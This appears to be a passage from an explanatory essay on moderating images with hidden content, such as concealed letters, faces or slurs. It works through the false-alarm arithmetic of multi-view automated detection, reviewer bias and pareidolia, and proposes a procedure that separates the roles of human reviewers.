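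### The cost of five views

Each added view also brings false alarms. Suppose 10 of a million images carry hidden harm. A monitor examines each image in five views, and in each view it catches 37% of the harmful images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the results in different views are independent, the shares it flags at least once are

harmful images: 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90%

harmless images: 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

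The monitor finds 9 of the 10 harmful images and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Other rules give a different balance.

| Rule | Harmful images found | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One view | About 4 | 1,000 |
| Flagged in any of five views | 9 | 4,990 |
| Flagged in at least two of five views | 6 | 10 |
| Flagged in any of 20 views | 10 | 19,800 |

Using five views looks practical. At 30 seconds per image, reviewers would need about 42 hours to check the flagged images, compared with more than 8,000 hours to check all one million. Using 20 views instead finds one more harmful image but adds nearly 15,000 false alarms, which take about 124 hours to check.

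Flagging an image only when two views agree misses any content that appears in just one of the five views, which is the content the extra views were meant to catch. The figures overstate this rule's benefit because they were calculated as if every view had the same chance of exposing every harmful image. The rule works better with neighbouring views, such as two slightly different thumbnail sizes, because real letters should appear in both.

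False alarms may not be independent either. A picture of railings that resemble letters could set off the monitor in all five views, which would bring the number of harmless images flagged closer to 1,000 than to 5,000. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve, and Chen and Soydaner's detector had a much higher rate on images that hid only digits.

Only about 1 image in 555 in the five-view queue is harmful, so reviewers would face the same problem as airport screeners who hardly ever see a weapon. If they dismissed half of the real cases, the system would remove four or five harmful images instead of nine. To reduce these misses, the review tool should open each image in the view that set off the monitor.

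### Imagined figures and who decides

Showing reviewers that view creates another risk, because people find faces and words in shapes that nobody designed. In the JPEG trial, when Testolina and colleagues showed workers two identical versions of a picture, many still chose one side as more damaged, most often the right, although they could answer "not sure". The bias disappeared once the researchers removed unreliable workers, so careless clicking is probably a better explanation than imagined damage. Review teams still need control pictures with nothing hidden in them, as tests of hints do.

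Matching answers from people who have had no hint are good evidence of a hidden word or hidden speech, but weaker evidence of a face. If each of three people sees a face in 20% of ordinary blurred pictures, then even if their answers are independent, all three will report a face in 0.8% of them, or about 40 of the 5,000 false alarms. That is more than four times the number of harmful images in the queue. The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to see faces in the same clouds.

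As with the phrases in reversed speech, agreement among raters also doesn't show that anyone put the figure there, since a cloud can resemble a symbol by chance. If the rule protects viewers from hateful images, a platform could act whenever enough ordinary users would see the symbol, whatever its origin. Before banning the person who posted it, the platform should also look for evidence of intent, such as the prompt, the caption or similar posts from the same account.

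The person who first spots a figure is poorly suited to judge it, because they can't look at the picture again without knowing what to look for. A fairer procedure would separate the roles. One reviewer would report the figure and the view in which it appears. Several others would then write down what they notice in that view, without a hint. Someone who knows the relevant language or symbols would judge what the figure means, and a person outside the group would hear any appeal.

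The platform would have to set the threshold in advance, as broadcasters do for flashes. It might act if at least half of 20 uninformed viewers name the same symbol in a thumbnail. With only 20 viewers, the standard error is about 11 percentage points near the threshold, so close results would need more viewers. Setting the threshold also means choosing whose perception counts. If only people with a colour vision deficiency can see a slur, the result from a random panel will nearly always fall below the threshold, and the slur will stay up.
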